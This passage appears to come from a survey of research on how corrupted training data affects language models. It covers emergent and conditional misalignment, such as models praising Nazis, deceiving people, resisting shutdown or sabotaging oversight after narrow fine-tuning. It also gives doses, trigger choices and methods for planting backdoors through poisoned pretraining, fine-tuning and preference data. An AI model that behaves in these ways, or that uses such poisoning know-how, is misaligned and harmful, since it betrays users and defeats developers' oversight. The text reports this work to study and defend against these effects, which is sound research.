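Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI itself, from research papers on deceptive models to films about murderous computers. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave may behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Some of the models also got synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either a bad action or a good one.

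The researchers then presented such situations as questions with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set but not the second.

| Training data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
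| With documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and simple dilution does not explain the difference. If a model's choices just reflected the mix of stories it had read, good stories would have to outweigh the earlier text by four to one to cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent (45/5 = 9). Bad stories with the same weight should then have raised the rate to (45 + 4 × 100)/5 = 89 per cent, but it rose only to 51, and on the second set of questions it didn't rise at all.

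Tice and colleagues note that in many of their good stories the AI considers the harmful option and then rejects it, which may teach more than never mentioning it. This could also explain why the stories worked better than filtering out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. Nobody has fully explained why 1 per cent of good text about AI helped a lot in this experiment while 1 per cent of hostile text did little damage, but the result is encouraging for defenders.

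The benefit persisted after the researchers turned the models into chatbots. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the chatbot trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the chatbot trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one.

The timing of the examples mattered more than their volume. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1 per cent of training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent in the finished chatbot, compared with 13.2 per cent when about ten times as many were spread throughout training. Bad text would presumably also have more influence near the end of training, and the models did become more misaligned, before chatbot training, when the bad examples came late. However, each condition had only one training run, and choosing between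 two written options is very different from the real decisions an AI agent makes.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on how firmly such lessons hold. They continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After they replaced 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

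The 2 per cent figure is misleading here, as the tiny shares are for backdoors, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives equally well. All the fine-tuning evidence about which motive should take priority came from those 164 examples.

In conversation, the model recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, but its decisions contradicted it. Questions about a model's beliefs may therefore miss a change in its behaviour, and text that instils a belief doesn't necessarily control what the model does.

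### Toxic text and the concept of toxicity

The evidence so far concerns behaviour and stated beliefs. Bad text can affect a model's internal representation of a concept differently, and some bad text may even improve it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained language models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data, while keeping the amount of clean text the same.

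Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, between its direction and that of any other concept. If N directions share M dimensions, the highest entanglement among them cannot be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

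For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. In a toy network of that size, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has seen almost no toxic text might likewise represent toxicity with a direction that mostly represents other concepts. Steering against toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

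Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head, one of the small units within a layer. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model whose training data was 25 per cent 4chan text than for the model trained with none. But accuracy rose much more for a few heads, which matters more for steering.

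The next table compares a model trained on clean text with one whose training text was 10 per cent 4chan posts. Toxicity is a score from 0 to 100 for the model's output. Loss is measured on ordinary text, so a rise means steering has damaged the model's general ability.

| Steering against toxicity | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
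| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The 4chan text made the unsteered model more toxic but made its toxicity much easier to remove by steering. When steering had damaged both models equally, to a loss of about 2.85, the model trained on 4chan scored 8.2 for toxicity and the clean one about 20. Steered toxicity was lowest at 10 per cent 4chan text and rose at higher percentages, though it stayed below the clean model's.

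Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, also worked better on the model with 10 per cent 4chan text, leaving it with a toxicity score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the two models' scores differed by less than two points. Under a strong automated jailbreak, the steered 4chan model complied with 38.5 per cent of 200 harmful requests and the steered clean model with 46 per cent. Without steering, both complied about 80 per cent of the time.

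These results are consistent with the damage that wrong labels do to steering vectors and concept bottleneck models. A 4chan post is a bad example to imitate, but it is a real example of toxicity. Adding it to the training data gives the model more correct information about the concept, whereas a toxic post labelled "harmless" gives it wrong information. However, without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts is more toxic.

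Li, Chen and colleagues stress that the best share of toxic data will probably differ for other models. Ten per cent of their data was about 2 billion tokens. If a model needs a certain number of toxic examples rather than a certain share, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would also need about 2 billion, or only about 0.015 per cent. An ordinary web crawl may already contain that much toxic text.

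## How much harmful fine-tuning data makes a model broadly misaligned?

Developers often fine-tune a model on only a few thousand examples, so each bad example has far more weight than it would in pretraining. Bad examples can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions selected by Betley's team, but only 6 per cent were on a broader set of 48.

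Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a security course. Neither kind of model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect also seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant, which looks malicious when it slips vulnerabilities into code unasked.

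All 6,000 examples in the original experiment were bad, so it could not show how small a dose is enough.

### Mixing right and wrong answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed that the effect is not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each domain, it also wrote separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any domain made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

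The test had 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, when someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues then varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the answers (1,500 examples) were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75 per cent (4,500 examples), and even then the misalignment was mild.

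These shares are much larger than the 0.00016 per cent that planted a backdoor in pretraining, mainly because every correct answer to a health question counteracts the wrong ones. Nothing in a question indicates whether its answer will be wrong, so wrong answers are as common among similar questions as they are in the whole dataset.

For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but for emergent misalignment the share seems to matter more. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on only bad career advice. Training on a random 5 per cent of their 5,900 examples, about 295, made the model at least as misaligned as training on all of them. Wang and colleagues mixed 300 bad examples with 5,700 correct answers, so that 5 per cent of the data was bad. The misalignment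 score stayed at zero. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed, but the obvious difference is the correct answers in the mixture.

### An internal change at 5 per cent

A model that scored zero could still have changed internally. To look for these changes, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on ordinary pretraining text.

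The researchers ran the 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on wrong answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. A rise alone doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and measured how misaligned it became. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent. They also steered misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether they became less misaligned.

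Ten features stood out, and the strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text and to role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models, trained on wrong answers or insecure code, from the aligned ones, trained on correct answers or secure code. Several of the other features concern sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

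This feature rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the health advice or code was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the main test too, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

The toxic persona feature could therefore serve as an early warning, although Wang and colleagues found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned. Someone looking for an unknown problem would not know which of the 2.1 million features to watch. When Wang and colleagues ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, so a search by hand might have found it.

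### Why published thresholds disagree

The most direct attempt to find a threshold is *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent were correct. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

The paper is inconsistent about how much incorrect data harms alignment. According to the abstract, training data that is 10 to 25 per cent incorrect badly harms performance in the domain but not moral alignment. The alignment graphs are consistent with this, showing noticeable harm only when more than 75 per cent of the data is wrong, and none for code. Yet the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in safety at 10 per cent.

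The graphs deserve more weight than the conclusion, which cites no measurements beyond those in the graphs. The conclusion also relies on a flawed comparison, because the point for 100 per cent correct data is the original GPT-4o, which had no fine-tuning. Any difference between that point and the one for 90 per cent could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the wrong answers.

Even so, in the graphs, the threshold for health advice is far above the 25 per cent that Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most likely next token. If a model would otherwise give misaligned answers 5 per cent of the time, this setting will mostly hide them.

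Dishonesty seems to appear at much lower shares of bad data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that mixing 1 to 5 per cent of misaligned examples into clean instruction data was enough to make models substantially dishonest. Reducing the share from 50 per cent improved honesty only marginally, so the first few per cent must have caused much of the damage. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes experiments of this type, which mixed bad medical answers with general-purpose instructions. Because general instructions contain few medical questions, the share of bad answers among the medical examples could be close to 100 per cent, which may be why such small overall shares have an effect.

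The model and the test matter as well. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. If a model showed a behaviour in a share r of its answers before training and r′ afterwards, they report the shift as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 for no change and 1 for the worst possible result. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 to 0.001 for Qwen3.8, with no clear relationship to model size. (The method of fine-tuning left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its resistance.)

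Training on one dataset of wrong mathematics produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but shifted deception by 0.31. Models often scored high for deception even before training. For a model that started at 60 per cent, that shift would mean a rise to about 72 per cent. The insecure code from the original experiment also produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions across these models, but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Researchers who used only those questions would have concluded that even a dose of 100 per cent was harmless. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the figures for single datasets are less certain than the overall pattern.

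### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious problem with measured thresholds. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on datasets of recipes in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the models gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions.

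The researchers then reworded the questions to mention fish or the sea. The GPT-4o model whose training data was 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time to someone who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. This was emergent misalignment, because the answers concerned more than recipes, but it appeared only in contexts that resembled the bad part of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

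This resembles an unintended backdoor because every fish recipe in the data was poisonous and every other recipe was safe, whatever the overall proportion of poisonous recipes.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models both with no special instructions and with an instruction to put the answer inside Python code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

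| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the standard test, GPT-4o seems almost unharmed even when 90 per cent of its fine-tuning data is insecure code. But when the test used the Python format, 20 per cent insecure code caused almost as much misalignment as 90 per cent, and even 5 per cent produced some misaligned answers. Some irregularities also don't show up in the average. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o was more misaligned at some intermediate share of insecure code than at higher ones, and the difference was too large to be chance.

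The type of clean data seems to matter as much as its quantity. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, and their model failed the standard test when 75 per cent of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used conversations to dilute the insecure code, and GPT-4o passed even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. A few helpful conversations show a model how to behave in the situations the standard test covers, but not how to behave when writing code. In that case, the test measures only how far the misalignment has spread into ordinary conversation, which could be much less than the total harm.

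A small fraction of corrupted data can also have a large effect that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset in which 90 answers, 2.9 per cent of the total, matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was innocuous by itself, and all 90 questions included a request for the same unusual format. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary. When users asked the fine-tuned model for its name in that format, it identified itself as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, but it behaved normally without the format.

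Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model can learn this separation without clean data. Saxena trained three open models on bad medical advice alone, and every request included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8 per cent of the time when a test question included the tag instruction, and at most 1 per cent when it didn't. Adding benign medical data made little difference.

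This is likely because the models had already seen huge numbers of untagged conversations before this fine-tuning, and that earlier training still determined their behaviour wherever the new data did not contradict it. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6 to 16 per cent of answers were misaligned even without the tags. Saxena attributes this to the overlap between finance and general knowledge.

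Conditional misalignment also weakens a defence called inoculation prompting. Developers pair the harmful training examples with an instruction that makes the behaviour expected, such as one telling the model it is malicious, and omit the instruction when they use the model. The method kept GPT-4.1 almost entirely aligned on the standard questions after training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues brought the misalignment back with system prompts as innocent as one describing the model as truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on models trained on secure code.

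### How much good data repairs the damage?

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least by the standard test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, only 0.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned (a single ambiguous case), and after 200, none were.

Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent after the same number of training steps. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal even after 180 steps.

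The repaired models may also be conditionally misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The finished model passed the standard test, but with the Python format it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times its rate without that format. This effect is small compared with that of mixing the same two kinds of data, so training on good data last seems to help much more than adding it to the mixture. This supports Wang and colleagues' advice to check the data near the end of training most carefully.

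### Some examples do more harm than others

A contamination fraction counts every bad example equally. Paulo and colleagues tested whether that is reasonable by estimating each example's influence function, meaning how much the model's misalignment would change if that example had slightly more weight. Such estimates can be wrong, so the researchers checked them by removing selected examples and retraining the model 12 times for each selection.

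The model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random 20 per cent of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20 per cent lowered the rate to about 40 per cent. Removing the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent, because those examples had been diluting the most influential ones.

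The contrast was larger in small training sets. Training on the most influential tenth of the data produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, while the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The most influential 1 per cent, or 59 examples, produced most of the full effect when the researchers repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. The 59 least influential examples had hardly any effect under the same conditions.

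It is not clear what makes an example influential. Advice that was clearly wrong and overconfident tended to have more influence, but the correlation was moderate. A standard classifier for harmful content predicted the effect less well than the influence estimates did. The most influential examples also differ between models. For car advice, influence estimates from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated runs of the same model. For career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative. A developer therefore can't rely on one model to find the most dangerous examples for another.

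All the examples in these experiments were bad, so the percentages are not thresholds for datasets that mix good and bad examples. But the results suggest that two datasets with the same contamination fraction could have very different effects, as we would expect from Huber's model.

### Does the data change a concept or select one?

A few hundred examples could change a model's behaviour on nearly every subject in two ways. They might distort what the model has learned about harm or good advice. Or the model might keep its existing concepts but start to play a different character, one it learned during pretraining.

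Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Pretraining text contains many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and a model has to represent them to predict what they write. A malicious character gives bad medical advice, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit a dataset of bad medical advice. This also strengthens the character's other behaviours. Results from reinforcement learning support this idea. Rewarding a model for inaccurate answers also produced emergent misalignment. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the rest of the character must have come from the model itself.

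Other evidence shows that such characters exist early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits, from OLMo 3 at 17 points during its pretraining. An "evil" vector extracted after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining still made the finished chatbot behave more maliciously when added to it. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so pretraining kept refining the trait long after it first appeared.

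Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses such a structure. He gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. In each of four unrelated domains, Nadaf summarised this difference with four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The directions from different domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

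Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it comes from one model. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, and may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. Removing the directions after training instead eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so training had changed something else as well. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting parameters linked to misalignment from one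 harmful domain often reduced the misalignment that later came from training on another.

If fine-tuning selects a character, a threshold that depends on the share of bad data makes sense. Suppose a model is choosing between a competent assistant, who answers 5 per cent of questions wrongly, and a malicious one, who answers 90 per cent wrongly. By Bayes' rule, each wrong answer in the data multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and each correct answer divides them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The odds rise over time only if the share of wrong answers is above

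log 9.5 / (log 18 + log 9.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

Below that share, more data of the same mixture would make the malicious assistant less likely, however many wrong answers it contained. If the alternative is a careless assistant who is wrong half the time, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. Both figures are in the same range as the 25 and 75 per cent that Wang and colleagues observed. This calculation is only an illustration, though, and by the same arithmetic, undoing 6,000 wrong answers would take about 7,700 correct ones, whereas the repair took 200. Training evidently gives recent examples much more weight than a simple tally would.

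The idea of a ready-made character also doesn't explain why some kinds of bad text have so little effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features similar to the toxic persona in four open models, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. These pages often described villains, domination and abuse. But when the models were fine-tuned on such pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable requests, they gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and many of their other answers were incoherent.

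The researchers then had a language model write new requests and answers based on the same pages. A thousand of these pairs raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.4 per cent, with far fewer incoherent answers. Pairs based on random web pages raised it to only 4.0 per cent in the same model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. If so, training on a web page about a villain need not make the model answer questions as a villain would.

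Different harmful data can produce different kinds of misalignment, however. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, and those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour in any of these models. The data seem to determine which mix of existing traits a model displays, and conditional misalignment shows that a model can also learn when to display it.

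## How much corrupted feedback distorts a model's idea of a good answer?

After fine-tuning a language model on chosen examples, developers usually train it on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model learns what "good" and "harmful" mean from these choices, so nobody has to write down definitions. Anyone who can alter enough of the choices can therefore change what the model learns these concepts to be.

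The standard statistical description, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a hidden score called its reward. A rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

p = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The rater picks A half the time when the difference in reward, or margin, is 0, and 90 per cent of the time when it is 2.2.

Developers use the comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which should give higher scores to the answers raters chose. The language model then writes answers, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts it towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

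### Random mistakes

Suppose careless raters flip each label with probability ε. They then record a preference for A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The distance from 50 per cent shrinks from p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the preferred answer stays the same if ε is below ½. Swapped labels shrink a steering vector by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, but here the factor applies to probabilities, and the margins shrink unevenly, as the table shows.

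| Flipped labels | Margin when p = 99.9% | Margin when p = 90% | Margin when p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.91 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2.19 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a close comparison keeps about 80 per cent of its margin, but the clearest one keeps only a third. Counting how often the reward model picks the right answer would not detect this shrinkage. The shrinkage could still matter in RLHF, because the penalty for a terrible answer would be much closer to the penalty for a mediocre one.

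Random flips also make it harder to learn which of two similarly good answers is better. If a fraction ε of comparisons is flipped, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent.

Experiments with random labels give broadly similar results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained with some labels replaced by random ones. Half of random labels are correct by chance, so 50 per cent random labels amount to 25 per cent flips. On RewardBench, a standard test, accuracy was 80.4 per cent with 25 per cent random labels, 75.7 per cent with 50 per cent, and close to chance when every label was random. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, probably because raters' preferences there are clearer.

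### Mistakes with a pattern

The formula applies separately to each kind of comparison, so, as with backdoors, the share of corrupted pairs within a topic matters more than the share in the whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs concern dangerous medication, and raters prefer the safe answer 95 per cent of the time. Flipping 600 of those pairs at random corrupts 0.6 per cent of the dataset but 60 per cent of the topic. The recorded preference for the safe answer falls to −0.2 × 0.95 + 0.6, or 41 per cent. An ideal learner would then rate the dangerous answer higher on this topic and behave normally on the rest.

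*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares flipping labels at random with flipping them according to answer length, in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Trained on clean data, the model favoured the right answer 63.3 per cent of the time. Flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random lowered this to 57.0 per cent, but flipping only 10 per cent according to length lowered it to 51.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. The figures are noisy, since flipping 20 per cent according to length did slightly less harm than flipping 10 per cent.

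A version of DPO designed for noisy labels reached 62.1 per cent accuracy with length-dependent flips in 10 per cent of the labels, and 44.9 per cent with flips in 40 per cent. Accuracy below 50 per cent suggests that the model had learned the pattern in the errors.

### Different doses for the reward model and the final model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons to simulate a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the pairs (212) cut a reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3 to 42.5 per cent. Poisoning 10 per cent cut it to 27.2 per cent, close to the 26.7 per cent that reversing every one of the clean model's choices would give. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall.

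Corrupting the final language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared only when 5 per cent of the pairs, or about 2,100, were poisoned, in both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. During PPO, the language model writes the answers instead of the attacker. It has to produce a harmful answer after the trigger before the reward model can reward it, and a model already trained to be harmless rarely does.

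When all the poisoned pairs were about murder, 3 per cent was enough to create a backdoor, but it worked poorly on other topics. Three per cent was also enough when PPO ran through the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5 per cent and a single pass. Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Since the size of the dataset never changed, another possible explanation is that repeated prompts have less effect than new ones.

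### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *PoisonBench* to train 22 models to mention a brand or a political subject after a trigger. With 3 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and 81.9 in the most affected. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

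The researchers also varied the poisoned share, r, from 0.01 to 5 per cent. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the frequency f of the word "Tesla" as

log f = 143.37r − 7.41.

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. At 0.1 per cent poison, the frequency would rise by only 15 per cent, from a baseline of 0.06 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically. The formula also can't hold at high doses, since some of the fits predict frequencies above 100 per cent.

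The choice of trigger mattered more than most changes in dose. With the same 3 per cent of poison, mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points when the trigger was a common question and by 93.6 points when it was a phrase that didn't fit the conversation. Ordinary prompts probably contain many sentences like the common question, which would lower the share of poison among similar prompts.

In another test, Fu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5 per cent of the pairs to damage one quality at a time. After the trigger, scores for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while scores for honesty fell by at most 12. Some models also generalised the trigger. When the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones as 2022 or 2023, these models became less helpful on prompts that gave the year as 2026 or 2027 too.

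### What later studies changed

The 5 per cent threshold applies to PPO, and DPO is easier to poison. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* reports that DPO led to harmful behaviour with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, while PPO required at least 4 per cent. The difference makes sense because every poisoned DPO pair contains the harmful answer, so the model doesn't need to generate it.

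In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that these thresholds also depend on earlier training. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, the preference data or both, using the same trigger. The shares in the table's first column are percentages of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data, so 0.5 per cent is about 22 examples.

| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned preference pairs | Training method | Attack success rate |
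|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | DPO | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | DPO | 60.8% |
| 0% | 5% | PPO | near zero |

Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals gave the backdoor a success rate above 90 per cent before preference training. Clean DPO or PPO then seemed to remove it, but a small amount of poisoned preference data brought it back. With PPO, poisoning both stages worked on the larger models but never on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The poisoned fine-tuning probably makes the model produce a few harmful answers after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model can then reward. Rando and Tramèr also included poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, although they report that their attack works without them.

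Attackers may not need to be hired as raters either. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user could plant false facts in a model or encourage insecure code with prompts and upvotes, if the developer trained on that feedback.

A model can learn a corrupted preference without fully acting on it, however. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10 per cent of the preference pairs were poisoned to make models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the planted preference, but it carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

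### The direction of "good" inside a reward model

A reward model is designed to represent "good answer" as a concept direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, w. The model computes an activation h at the end of the answer, and the reward is the dot product w·h. The reward is positive when the angle between h and w is less than 90 degrees.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured how bad comparisons change this geometry. They took two leading open reward models, trained on 26 million comparisons, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs in which harmful medical or financial advice was labelled as better. Before this further training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in their tests on eight domains. Afterwards, it did so 87.6 per cent of the time with the medical pairs and 97.6 per cent with the financial pairs. A thousand pairs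 are only 0.004 per cent of 26 million, but they came last and were not mixed with correct pairs.

The direction w turned by less than half a degree, but the activations moved much more. Before this training, activations for sound answers averaged 77.9 degrees from w and those for harmful answers 92.8 degrees, a gap of 14.9 degrees. Afterwards, activations for harmful answers were 1.1 to 1.4 degrees closer to w than those for sound answers.

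Most of this change was unrelated to harm. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The gap shrank to 1.2 degrees, yet the model still preferred the sound answer over the harmful one about 90 per cent of the time. Narrow training of any kind may therefore preserve the concept of a good answer but leave it so fragile that a further turn of two or three degrees reverses it. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the gap has to shrink for the concept to reverse.

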